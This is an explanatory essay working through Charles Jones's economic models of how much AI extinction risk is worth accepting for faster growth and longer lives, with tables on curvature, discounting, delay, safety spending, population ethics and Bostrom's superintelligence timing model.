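As γ rises from 1.01 to 3, the cutoff for growth falls by a factor of about 19, while the cutoff for a halved death rate falls by only a tenth. Higher curvature therefore removes most of the value of extra consumption but barely affects the value of a lower death rate.

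With γ = 2, almost all of the 29% comes from longevity. An AI that halved the death rate but left growth unchanged would justify a risk of 25.8%, and raising growth to 10% would add only about three percentage points.

When utility is close to log, growth justifies more risk than the lower death rate. The two benefits justify the same risk when γ is about 1.08, and at any higher γ the lower death rate justifies more. Once γ is above about 1.3, halving the death rate justifies more risk than even infinite consumption. Longevity can therefore matter more than consumption when γ is below 2, but only if utility is somewhat more curved than log.

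How the two benefits interact also depends on γ. With γ = 1.01, faster growth alone makes the future 54% more valuable and a lower death rate alone makes it 40% more valuable, but together they make it 134% more valuable. Growth keeps making later years much better, so living to see them is worth more. With γ = 2, the separate gains are 5% and 35%, and the combined gain is 41%, barely more than their sum, because later years are only slightly better than earlier ones.

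### Why the answer is always about one in four

The longevity cutoffs are all close to 25%, and a simpler case shows why. Suppose consumption never changed, so that every year of life had the same utility, u. At an effective discount rate of 2%, the future would be worth u/0.02, or 50u. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5% and raises the value to u/0.015, or about 67u. The cutoff is

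δ* = 1 − (u/0.02)/(u/0.015) = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%.

The utility of a year cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on γ or on whether a year of life is worth six years of consumption or sixty. If halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, it justifies a one-in-four chance of losing that future. Houlden uses this special case to explain why Jones's cutoffs for a higher γ seem to approach 25%.

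The actual cutoffs are slightly above 25% because incomes grow, and a lower death rate gives more weight to later years, when people are richer. With γ at 2 or 3, those years can be only a little better than today, so growth raises the cutoff by less than one percentage point. With γ = 1.01, it raises the cutoff by about three points.

Life expectancy doubles in this calculation, from 100 years to 200, but the future becomes only a third more valuable. The planner discounts for more than deaths. Impatience, less the birth rate, contributes 1% to the effective discount rate, and medical progress doesn't change that part. (In real populations, where most deaths happen in old age, halving the death rate would add far fewer than 100 years.)

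### "In the same units"

Jones explains the result by saying that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk. To compare extra consumption with a death, the planner has to convert the consumption into utility, and if utility is bounded, even a huge amount of consumption adds very little. A lower death rate needs no such conversion because it adds years of life, which are what extinction takes away. With γ = 2, those years have a utility between 6 and 7.

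As people get richer, they also value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. After 23 years of 10% growth, consumption would be ten times today's, and with γ = 2 a year of life would be worth 69 years of consumption at that level, compared with six today. People that rich would find medical progress far more attractive than further growth. But they would also lose proportionally more from extinction, so a higher value of life doesn't by itself make risking extinction for longer lives any better or worse.

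The comparison is easiest to see if the danger from AI is spread over time. Suppose AI has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone, and other causes kill people at the rate m. A person's chance of surviving T years is then

e^(−(δ+m)T).

Only the sum of the extinction risk and the ordinary death rate matters. If AI brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.5% but cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each person still has a 1% chance of dying in any year. Any extra consumption is then a pure gain, however small its value. Jones illustrates this in his 2025 slides by saying that each person dies from either cancer or AI. He writes that people with high living standards need more years to enjoy what they already have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

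The summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy describes the change as a move from trading "lives vs consumption" to trading "lives vs lives". If AI only raises consumption, a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 is mostly protecting a future that is already good. But if AI can also prevent deaths from cancer, heart disease and other ordinary causes, refusing it means losing lives too.

In Jones's one-time gamble, however, the lives lost and the lives saved are far apart in time. The table below shows a person's chance of being alive without AI and their chance if the planner accepts a 25% extinction risk to halve the death rate.

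| Years from now | Alive without AI | Alive with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 | 82% | 68% |
| 58 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 45% |
| 200 | 14% | 28% |

The gamble raises a person's life expectancy from 100 years to 150 (75% of 200), but for the first 58 years the person is more likely to be dead with AI than without it. Because the gains come later, giving the distant future more weight raises the planner's cutoff for longevity. It lowers the singularity cutoff without longevity gains.

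The expected population follows the same pattern. It is a quarter smaller at first and overtakes the population without AI after 58 years, when many of those alive will have been born after the decision. Births and deaths enter the welfare formula only through the difference between them, so keeping an existing person alive counts the same as adding a new one. If AI left the death rate at 1% and raised the birth rate by half a percentage point, the cutoff would still be 25.8%, although nobody would live any longer. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* criticises Jones for holding the birth rate fixed, on the grounds that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too.

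## How the acceptable risk changes with the assumptions

Jones considers only one gain in longevity, a halved death rate that doubles life expectancy to 200 years. That is a very large gain, and a smaller one would justify less risk. His equation also gives the cutoff for other death rates, growth rates, discount rates and values of a life-year. Each figure below comes from changing one of these inputs and keeping Jones's values for the rest. γ is 2 unless stated otherwise.

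### Smaller and larger gains in longevity

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% and life expectancy to 125 years, which means a death rate of 0.8%. Welfare is then 7/0.018 − 1/0.118, or 380.4, compared with 325 without AI. The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 14.6%, about half of what Jones finds for a life expectancy of 200.

| Life expectancy with AI | Yearly death rate | Cutoff if growth stays at 2% | Cutoff if growth rises to 10% |
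|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 111 years | 0.9% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| 125 years | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| 150 years | 0.67% | 17.2% | 21.0% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 400 years | 0.25% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| No ordinary deaths | 0 | 51.3% | 53.0% |

Each tenth of a percentage point off the death rate adds about five percentage points to the cutoff. If every year of life had the same utility, a fall in the death rate from m₀ to m₁ would justify a risk of exactly

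δ* = (m₀ − m₁) / (ρ − b + m₀).

With Jones's numbers the denominator is 2%, so removing 0.1% from the death rate justifies a 5% risk.

The extra risk justified by each added year of life falls quickly. The first 25 extra years justify a risk of about 10%, but going from 200 years to 400 adds only 13 percentage points, because most of those years are far in the future and heavily discounted. Even abolishing ordinary death would justify only about a 50% risk of extinction, because half of the effective discount rate doesn't come from deaths and would remain.

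The size of the growth gain matters much less. If AI raised growth to 5% instead of 10%, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 3.2% with no gain in longevity, and from 29% to 28% with a halved death rate. Growth of 30% would raise the two cutoffs to only 6.3% and 29.9%.

### How many years of life growth is worth

We can also ask what gain in longevity would be worth as much as faster growth. A future with 10% growth and an unchanged death rate is worth 341.7. With growth left at 2%, the death rate that gives the same welfare solves

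7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.03 + m) = 341.7.

To the planner, raising growth from 2% to 10% forever is worth as much as cutting the death rate to about 0.906%, which adds about ten years to life expectancy, bringing it to 110. An AI that prevented slightly fewer than one in ten ordinary deaths, and did nothing else, would therefore be as valuable as one that delivered this growth, which would multiply incomes fiftyfold in forty years. Infinite consumption is worth about 16 extra years of life.

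The exchange rate depends heavily on γ.

| Curvature, γ | Extra years of life worth as much as 10% growth | Extra years worth as much as infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 163 | No number is enough |
| 1.5 | 24 | 46 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Near log utility, people would have to live to 263 for longevity to be worth as much as 10% growth, and even eliminating all ordinary deaths would be worth less than infinite consumption. With γ = 3, four more years of life are enough to match 10% growth.

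A medical advance that added ten years at the end of life would be worth less today than one that lowered the death rate at every age, because its benefits would come later.

By the same arithmetic, a small rise in the ordinary death rate could cancel the benefit of faster growth. If AI raised growth to 10% but also raised the ordinary death rate from 1% to 1.1%, welfare would be 325.1, almost exactly what it is without AI, so the planner would accept practically no extinction risk. AI-assisted crime, war or engineered diseases could increase deaths by that much without coming close to causing extinction.

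### The value of a life-year

Changing v from Jones's figure of 6 has a large effect on the cutoff for growth and almost none on the cutoff for longevity.

| Value of a life-year, v | 10% growth alone | Halved death rate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 26.5% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.1% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 25.5% | 27.6% |

Faster growth adds the equivalent of 16.7 years of today's consumption to welfare, whatever the value of v. A higher v makes the future that extinction would destroy more valuable but leaves this gain unchanged, so faster growth justifies a smaller risk. A lower death rate adds life-years, so its benefit rises with v, as does the loss from extinction.

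The value of v is uncertain even within Jones's own work. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the $10 million but puts consumption per person at $56,000. Spreading the $10 million over 40 years of life, as before, gives a v of about 4.5 and raises the cutoff for growth alone to about 6%.

No reasonable v makes growth more important than longevity when γ is 2. Growth of 10% would justify more risk than a halved death rate only if v were below about 0.2, so that people valued a year of life at less than a fifth of what they consume in it. Even infinite consumption would justify more risk than a halved death rate only if v were below about 0.7. Both thresholds are below Rosen's minimum of 1.

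Near log utility, the value of life, v, does affect which benefit matters more. With γ = 1.01 and v = 3, growth alone justifies a 49% risk of extinction, and a halved death rate justifies 31%. The two justify equal risks when v is about 9, and above that the halved death rate justifies more. Discounting future life-years at 3% a year gives a v of nearly 11, so the claim that growth matters most under log utility depends on the fairly low value of life that Jones uses.

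### The discount rate

Jones sets ρ − b, the rate of impatience minus the birth rate, at 1%. The next table shows how the acceptable risk changes when the planner gives less weight to the future.

| ρ − b | 10% growth alone | Halved death rate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 13.8% |

The longevity cutoff falls by half when ρ − b rises from 1% to 3%. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate by half a percentage point in both cases, which is a quarter of a 2% rate but only an eighth of a 4% rate. The "one in four" result therefore depends far more on the discount rate than on γ or v, at least while γ is 2 or more.

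The cutoff for growth barely changes. Heavier discounting reduces the value of being rich later on, but it also makes people care less that ordinary growth would have made them rich eventually. Most of the gain from faster growth comes in the first few decades, when people are still well below the utility ceiling. Even so, ρ − b would have to reach about 9% before growth justified as much risk as a halved death rate. (Rates near zero push the longevity cutoff up sharply, mainly because they give more weight to future generations.)

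### Deaths that medicine would prevent anyway

Jones assumes that without AI, the death rate would stay at 1% forever. But life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century, and medicine would presumably keep improving without AI. If the death rate without AI were 0.75%, that future would be worth 373.3 instead of 325. An AI that raised growth to 10% and lowered the death rate to 0.5% would then justify an extinction risk of 18.5%, compared with Jones's 29%.

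AI might also bring forward advances that would have come later. Suppose ordinary research would halve the death rate after 50 years, whereas AI halves it immediately. With 10% growth as well, the cutoff is 19.8%. If ordinary research needed only 20 years, the cutoff would be 12.3%. A cutoff near 29% is defensible only if most of the gain in longevity would never happen without AI.

This correction has little effect on the cutoff for growth, because Jones already includes 2% growth in the world without AI. He assumes that world has ordinary economic progress but no medical progress, which somewhat overstates the importance of longevity relative to growth.

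### Benefits that arrive after the danger

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), Jones argues that "weak links" will delay AI's large gains. This is a reason to doubt his earlier equation's assumption that the benefits begin on the first day. A weak link is a task that limits total output because improvements in other tasks can't make up for it. For example, computers now invert matrices almost instantly, but economists still have to decide which matrix to invert.

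In the simplest version of his model, making one task infinitely productive multiplies total output by

1/(1 − s),

where s is the share of GDP that the task accounts for. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so, as Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026, infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. In the gamble model, a one-time gain of 2% with no change in growth would justify an extinction risk of only 0.15%. If AI made tasks worth half of GDP infinitely productive, output would double, and the cutoff would be 3.7%.

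The article still leaves room for much faster growth once machines can do nearly everything. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on his blog Conversable Economist, the journal's managing editor reads the article as a case for modest effects until then. According to the author note in a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, approached Jones after the article had reached proofs, and he has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

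Weak links may also bring the dangers sooner, because production needs every link to work, while an attacker only has to break one. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. It would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

We can see how delayed benefits change the cutoffs by keeping the extinction risk at the start and holding growth and the death rate at their ordinary levels for some years before they improve.

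| Benefits begin after | Cutoff, 10% growth alone | Cutoff, 10% growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 10 years | 3.3% | 24.7% |
| 20 years | 2.3% | 20.8% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| 50 years | 0.7% | 12.2% |

A delay reduces the value of growth gains more than the value of longevity gains. Discounting alone halves the value of a longevity gain with every 35 years of delay. The value of a growth gain halves every 17 years, because ordinary growth also brings people closer to the ceiling and leaves AI less to add.

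The cutoff would fall to about 10%, roughly a third of Jones's figure, if AI's benefits began after 20 years and medicine without AI would have halved the death rate after 50 years. This still assumes that AI raises growth to 10% forever and doubles life expectancy.

The delay could be shorter or longer for medicine than for the economy as a whole. Drug discovery may speed up early, but clinical trials are a weak link too, and a treatment that slows ageing would take decades to show its full effect on death rates.

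### Why a risk below the cutoff can still be too high

All these cutoffs compare using AI now with never using it, so they leave out the option of waiting. A planner who faces a 10% risk, well below the cutoff of 29%, might still do better to wait if the risk would fall to 5%.

The equation can say something about waiting if we apply it to a later start. With 10% growth, a halved death rate and a 10% risk, using AI now has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 458, or 412. Ten more years of ordinary life are worth 55, and everything after that, seen from today, is worth 376 if AI then goes well. Waiting ten years is therefore better if

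55 + (1 − δ) × 376 > 412,

which requires the risk to fall to about 5.1% or less. The next table gives the same calculation for other risks, and for a wait of only one year.

| Risk today | Wait one year if the risk would fall below | Wait ten years if the risk would fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.8% | 23.4% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 4.4% | Never worth it |

For a planner facing a 25% risk, a reduction of less than a fifth of a percentage point is enough to justify waiting a year. The risk is so close to the cutoff that using AI now is hardly better than never using it, so the planner loses very little by waiting. At lower risks, the planner loses more by waiting, because the future they give up would probably have been good. At a 5% risk, going ahead is better than waiting ten years, even if the wait would make AI perfectly safe.

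Most of the loss from delaying AI comes from longevity. If AI offers both longer lives and growth, a ten-year delay reduces the value of the future by 5.8%. If it offered only 10% growth, the same delay would reduce that value by 1.6%, and a planner facing a 4% extinction risk would wait ten years to lower it to 2.9%. The prospect of longer lives therefore raises the risk worth taking and makes delay more harmful, since people die in the meantime.

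The calculation assumes that nobody else builds AI while the planner waits, but companies can't assume this. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the AI labs face a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Each lab keeps racing because it expects the others to continue even if it stops, and it may also believe that it is safer than they are. A lab in this position compares its own AI with a rival's, so it can't use the social planner's cutoff, which compares AI with no AI at all, to decide whether racing is justified.

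### What to spend on lowering the risk

A planner who accepts a risk would still pay to reduce it. In the gamble model with a halved death rate, each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 1% of 458 years of consumption, or about 4.6 years. That is about $180,000 for every person alive today, including the value of people born later. If AI brought only faster growth, the figure would be about $137,000. Longer lives therefore raise the cutoff for acceptable risk, but they also make safety about a third more valuable, because extinction would destroy more value.

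In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI in any case and asks how much a selfish person would give up to make it safer. He compares the risk with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of about 0.3%. To avoid infection, people cut back economic activity, reducing US GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

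Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up. Using an earlier model, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid all Covid deaths, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (printed with a date earlier than the paper it discusses), Lashkari (2023) adds that Covid had identifiable deaths and well-defined costs, whereas it is less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it.

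In Jones's spending model, a person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here x is safety spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if consumed.

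For his baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1% and assumes that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. With a $10 million value of life and γ = 2, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because most of these inputs are guesses, he also runs 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks from 0 to 2% and values of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. (The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a minister's lecture, gives the figure of just over 8% as the baseline, but it is the average of the simulations.)

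These results appear too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than one and a half years of GDP, or about $136,000 a person. It reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lower consumption when calculating the loss of utility.

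If we count all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, so the best level of spending is zero. The case for spending then depends much more on the size of the risk. If the initial risk is 5% and the other inputs are unchanged, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still defend a large budget, but doing so is much harder at a risk of 1%, unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

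Jones's simpler argument, that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, still holds after this correction. But that sum is the most a selfish person should pay in total, and only for measures that remove the whole risk. In May 2026, Jones said a much smaller budget would be easy to justify: a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year. A budget of that size could go to the most effective measures first, and these may reduce the risk far more per dollar than his baseline assumes.

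Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. If slowing down is the most effective measure, the main loss is the benefits people miss while they wait. As the calculation above shows, that loss is small if AI only makes people richer and much larger if it also lowers death rates.

Longer lives play only a minor part in the spending paper. The baseline uses today's value of life, and Jones allows for AI's benefits, such as longer lives, only in the upper part of the range of values he simulates. Raising the value of life from $10 million to $15 million increases optimal spending from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP. This is consistent with the gamble model, where longevity also makes safety more valuable.

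The planner in the gamble model adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, while the person in the spending model cares only about people alive today. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population, to the spending model, the value at stake triples. The optimal level of spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, or from zero to between 2% and 3% if we count all ten years of lost consumption.

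## How the result depends on whose lives are counted

Births and deaths affect welfare in Jones's model only through population growth, n = b − m. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises n by half a percentage point, and the whole benefit of longer lives comes from this faster growth. After a century, the population is 65% larger than it would otherwise have been.

On the total view, longer lives count only because they increase the number of people alive. If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, the population growth rate n would stay the same, and halving the death rate would justify no extinction risk at all, even though life expectancy had doubled. The birth rate could well fall this much. With birth and death rates of 1%, people live for 100 years on average and have one child each (two per couple). If they lived for 200 years and still had one child each, spread over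 their longer lives, the birth rate would halve too.

### A world with a fixed number of births

Jones recognises that with a constant birth rate, longer lives make the population grow faster forever. To show that his result doesn't depend on this, he imagines a world with N births every year, in which everyone lives exactly LE years and each year of life has utility u(c). At any time N × LE people are alive, so without discounting, expected welfare is

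W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling LE from 100 to 200 doubles welfare, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

The example removes the permanent rise in population growth, but the population still doubles. With a million births a year, 100 million people are alive when lives last 100 years and 200 million when they last 200. The formula leaves out the century this increase would take. The number of births doesn't change, so the population is larger only because the same people live twice as long.

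We can make the same assumption in Jones's gamble model. Suppose impatience, ρ, is 2% and birth and death rates are both 1%, which gives his effective discount rate of 2% and a stable population. Leave consumption growth aside. If AI halves the death rate and the yearly number of births stays the same, the population gradually doubles. The future becomes a fifth more valuable, rather than a third as in Jones's version, and the cutoff is

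δ* = (m₀ − m₁) / (ρ + m₀) = 0.005/0.03 = 16.7%.

The birth rate no longer appears, because each person's life becomes a fifth more valuable no matter when they are born. Jones's cutoff of about 25% is higher because his birth rate is fixed per person, so people who live longer also have more children.

### Counting only people alive today

Jones's formula can also describe a planner who cares only about people alive today. Setting b to zero excludes anyone born later, so the population in the formula is the number of today's people who are still alive. A lower death rate benefits them by keeping them alive longer. If impatience is 1%, the effective discount rate is again 2%, and every cutoff in Jones's main table stays the same, including the 4.9% and the 29%. Jones specifies only the difference ρ − b, so his results apply to either planner.

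The two planners disagree once we fix how impatient they are. The next table shows the cutoff when the death rate halves and consumption again does not grow.

| Impatience, ρ | Only people alive today count | Everyone counts, fixed number of births | Everyone counts, birth rate fixed at 1% per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 1% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6% | 31% | 31% | 83% |

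If AI doesn't change the number of births, counting future people doesn't change the longevity cutoff. Counting them makes extinction worse, but it also adds people who would benefit from longer lives, and the two effects cancel. The cutoffs for a planner who counts future people and one who counts only people alive today differ only because of additional births, whose importance grows quickly as impatience falls. With no impatience, the planner who counts only people alive today would accept a 50% risk, the same as in Jones's steady-state example.

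### When the far future counts for more

Jones also considers a planner who discounts the future much less. He lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and calculates the results for a singularity with and without a halved death rate.

| Curvature, γ | Singularity, ρ − b = 1% | Singularity, ρ − b = −0.45% | Singularity and halved death rate, ρ − b = 1% | Singularity and halved death rate, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
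| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

With γ = 2, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk by more than half if AI only raises consumption, but triples it if AI also halves the death rate. Jones calls the second result a surprise.

As in Growiec and Prettner's model, patience lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% because ordinary growth would bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff does too. Jones compares this with the philosopher William MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future* that the long-term future matters enormously.

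The risk rises to 91% because the calculation divides by the effective discount rate, which is close to zero with AI. Without AI, the rate is −0.45% + 1%, or 0.55%, and a constant level of welfare adds up to 182 years' worth. With AI, the rate is only 0.05%, and the total is 2,000 years' worth. The future with AI is therefore 11 times as valuable, and a planner would accept a risk of about 91% (10/11) to reach it. If Jones had lowered ρ − b a little further, to −0.5%, the future with AI would have been infinitely valuable, and the planner would have accepted any risk short of certain extinction.

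Nearly all of this extra value lies in the distant future. With AI, more than three quarters of welfare comes after year 500, compared with 6% without it. The 91% therefore depends on population growth staying half a percentage point higher for many centuries.

The result also depends on longer-lived people having more children. Suppose the planner gives every generation equal weight, with ρ at zero and a yearly birth rate of 0.45%. People who live for 100 years have an average of 0.45 children each, so every generation is less than half the size of the last. If they live for 200 years at the same birth rate, they have 0.9 children each and the population barely shrinks. But if longer-lived people still had 0.45 children each, the effective discount rate with AI would be 0.275% instead of 0.05%, and the cutoff would be about 52% instead of 91%.

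A planner who counts only people alive today would never reach a cutoff of 91% in this model. Even with no impatience, the cutoff for a singularity with a halved death rate would be 52%. Reaching 91% requires a planner who takes the total view and also expects longer lives to raise the number of births for centuries. Many longtermists, who think the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, would accept the total view but not the assumption about births.

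### Whether longer lives would enlarge the population for good

Population forecasts give some reason to doubt that births would rise. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley consider a treatment that delays ageing and death by 20 years in a population already set to shrink. They estimate that raising life expectancy from 80 to 100 would eventually make the population about 25% larger than without the treatment, because the same number of people would be born but they would live longer. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in 2086. If everyone received the treatment in 2050, the population would peak around 2100 instead and then decline.

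Without discounting, a lasting 25% gain would justify an extinction risk of 20%. For a longtermist, this conclusion depends on the gain lasting, and economists' models of fertility differ on whether such gains do. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) compare three of these models to examine whether the population would recover from a catastrophe that killed many people but not everyone. Much of their reasoning also applies to a rise in population.

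In one model, social norms determine how many children people have. If half of humanity died, the survivors would have families of the usual size and the population would stay half as large as it would have been. By the same reasoning, a population that grew because people lived longer would stay larger.

The Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, assumes that parents weigh children against their own consumption. After many deaths, wages rise because workers are scarce. Parents can then afford children more easily, but they lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. They warn against relying on these exact numbers, but the model gives no general reason to expect a change in population to fade.

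In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so changes in its size fade over time. After a catastrophe, survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population returns to its old size. If people lived longer, more of them would share the same resources, and births would fall until the population returned to the level those resources could support.

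A longtermist may expect births to fall along with deaths, leaving the same number of people alive in each future century. On the total view, halving the death rate would then add almost nothing to long-run welfare. Extinction would still eliminate all future welfare, so the acceptable risk would fall towards zero, just as it does when AI only raises consumption.

Most economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden mention that it could become relevant again if evolution favours groups that have many children, or if growth driven by AI continues until it runs into limits on land or energy. So the kind of AI that could bring about Jones's singularity might also create conditions in which longer lives no longer increase the population.

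AI might also expand resources, for example by helping people settle other galaxies. This would raise the population permanently even in the Malthusian model. But Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that each year of delay puts only 0.00000002% of the reachable universe out of reach. Starting settlement a century earlier would therefore justify an extinction risk of about two in 100 million, if everything else stayed the same.

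The gain would also be temporary if AI only brought forward medical advances that people would have made anyway. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post about the 2025 book version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between making a permanent improvement, which becomes more valuable the longer humanity lasts, and reaching the same improvement sooner, which does not. Suppose AI doubles lifespans a century before ordinary research would have done so, and humanity lasts another 100,000 years. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, that head start would justify an extinction risk of only about 0.05%.

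### Giving additional people less weight

Jones's planner values the ten-billionth person as much as the first. The blogger harsimony proposes changing this in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. The post first replaces b − m with a single population growth rate that AI can raise directly, through either more births or fewer deaths. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth and eventually passes 100%, which is impossible for a probability. This happens because the formula is no longer valid once the population grows faster than the planner discounts the future.

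To prevent such extreme results, harsimony makes utility concave in population, which means that each additional person adds less to welfare the more people there already are. This is the same idea as curvature in consumption, applied to the number of people. One version uses the logarithm of the population and another a function with a ceiling. For a singularity that also raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the post gives these cutoffs:

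| Model | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original, with a halved death rate | 30% |
| Population growth doubles, all people count equally | 52% |
| Population growth doubles, logarithm of population | 36% |
| Population growth doubles, utility of population has a ceiling | 8% |

The post also lists published estimates of the actual risk from AI, with a median of 25%. A risk of that size would be too high only in the last model.

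In that model, population growth has no visible effect on the result because today's population is already so close to the ceiling that additional people add almost nothing. The remaining 8% must therefore come from infinite consumption. That figure is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for a singularity without longer lives.

The logarithmic version is flawed because its results depend on the unit used to count people. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a world whose population stayed at its present size would be worth no more than an extinct one.

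A planner could avoid this problem by using the square root of the population, which is zero only if nobody is alive. In the earlier example with 2% impatience and a stable population, this would lower the cutoff for a halved death rate from 25% to 12.5%. But any such rule also reduces the value of longer lives for people who already exist, because the formula doesn't distinguish them from additional people.

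### Bostrom's model of people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out additional people entirely. He is well known for arguing that the enormous number of possible future people makes preventing extinction a priority. In this paper he instead adopts the person-affecting view and asks how AI would change the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares them to a patient who needs dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so people alive today aren't safe in a world without superintelligence either.

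His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, they either all die at once, with probability x, or can expect to live another 1,400 years, as they would if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

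which holds for any x below 97%. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's general formula also allows life to become better as well as longer. With m for the death rate, q for the quality of life, and 0 and 1 for the futures without and with superintelligence, the limit is

x = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life were twice as good after the launch, the limit for the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

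When the quality of life stays the same, Bostrom's calculation is Jones's longevity calculation with births and impatience both set to zero. Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are higher than Jones's mainly because he counts a year of life in the distant future as much as this year. With discounting, the same gains in life expectancy justify much less risk.

| Remaining life expectancy with superintelligence | No discounting | Discounting at 1% a year | Discounting at 3% a year |
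|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 69% | 44% |

At a discount rate of 3%, even an endless life would justify a risk of only 45%. Bostrom's later models include discounting and assume that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. The models also allow for delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high.

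Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and sets aside possibilities such as AI systems with moral status of their own. He also warns that nobody controls the timing of AI and that a badly designed pause could do harm, so the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Who gains most among the living

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but this varies widely. Bostrom writes that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. To see how much people's interests differ, suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life.

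| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk that doesn't lower life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 70 | 90 | 22% |

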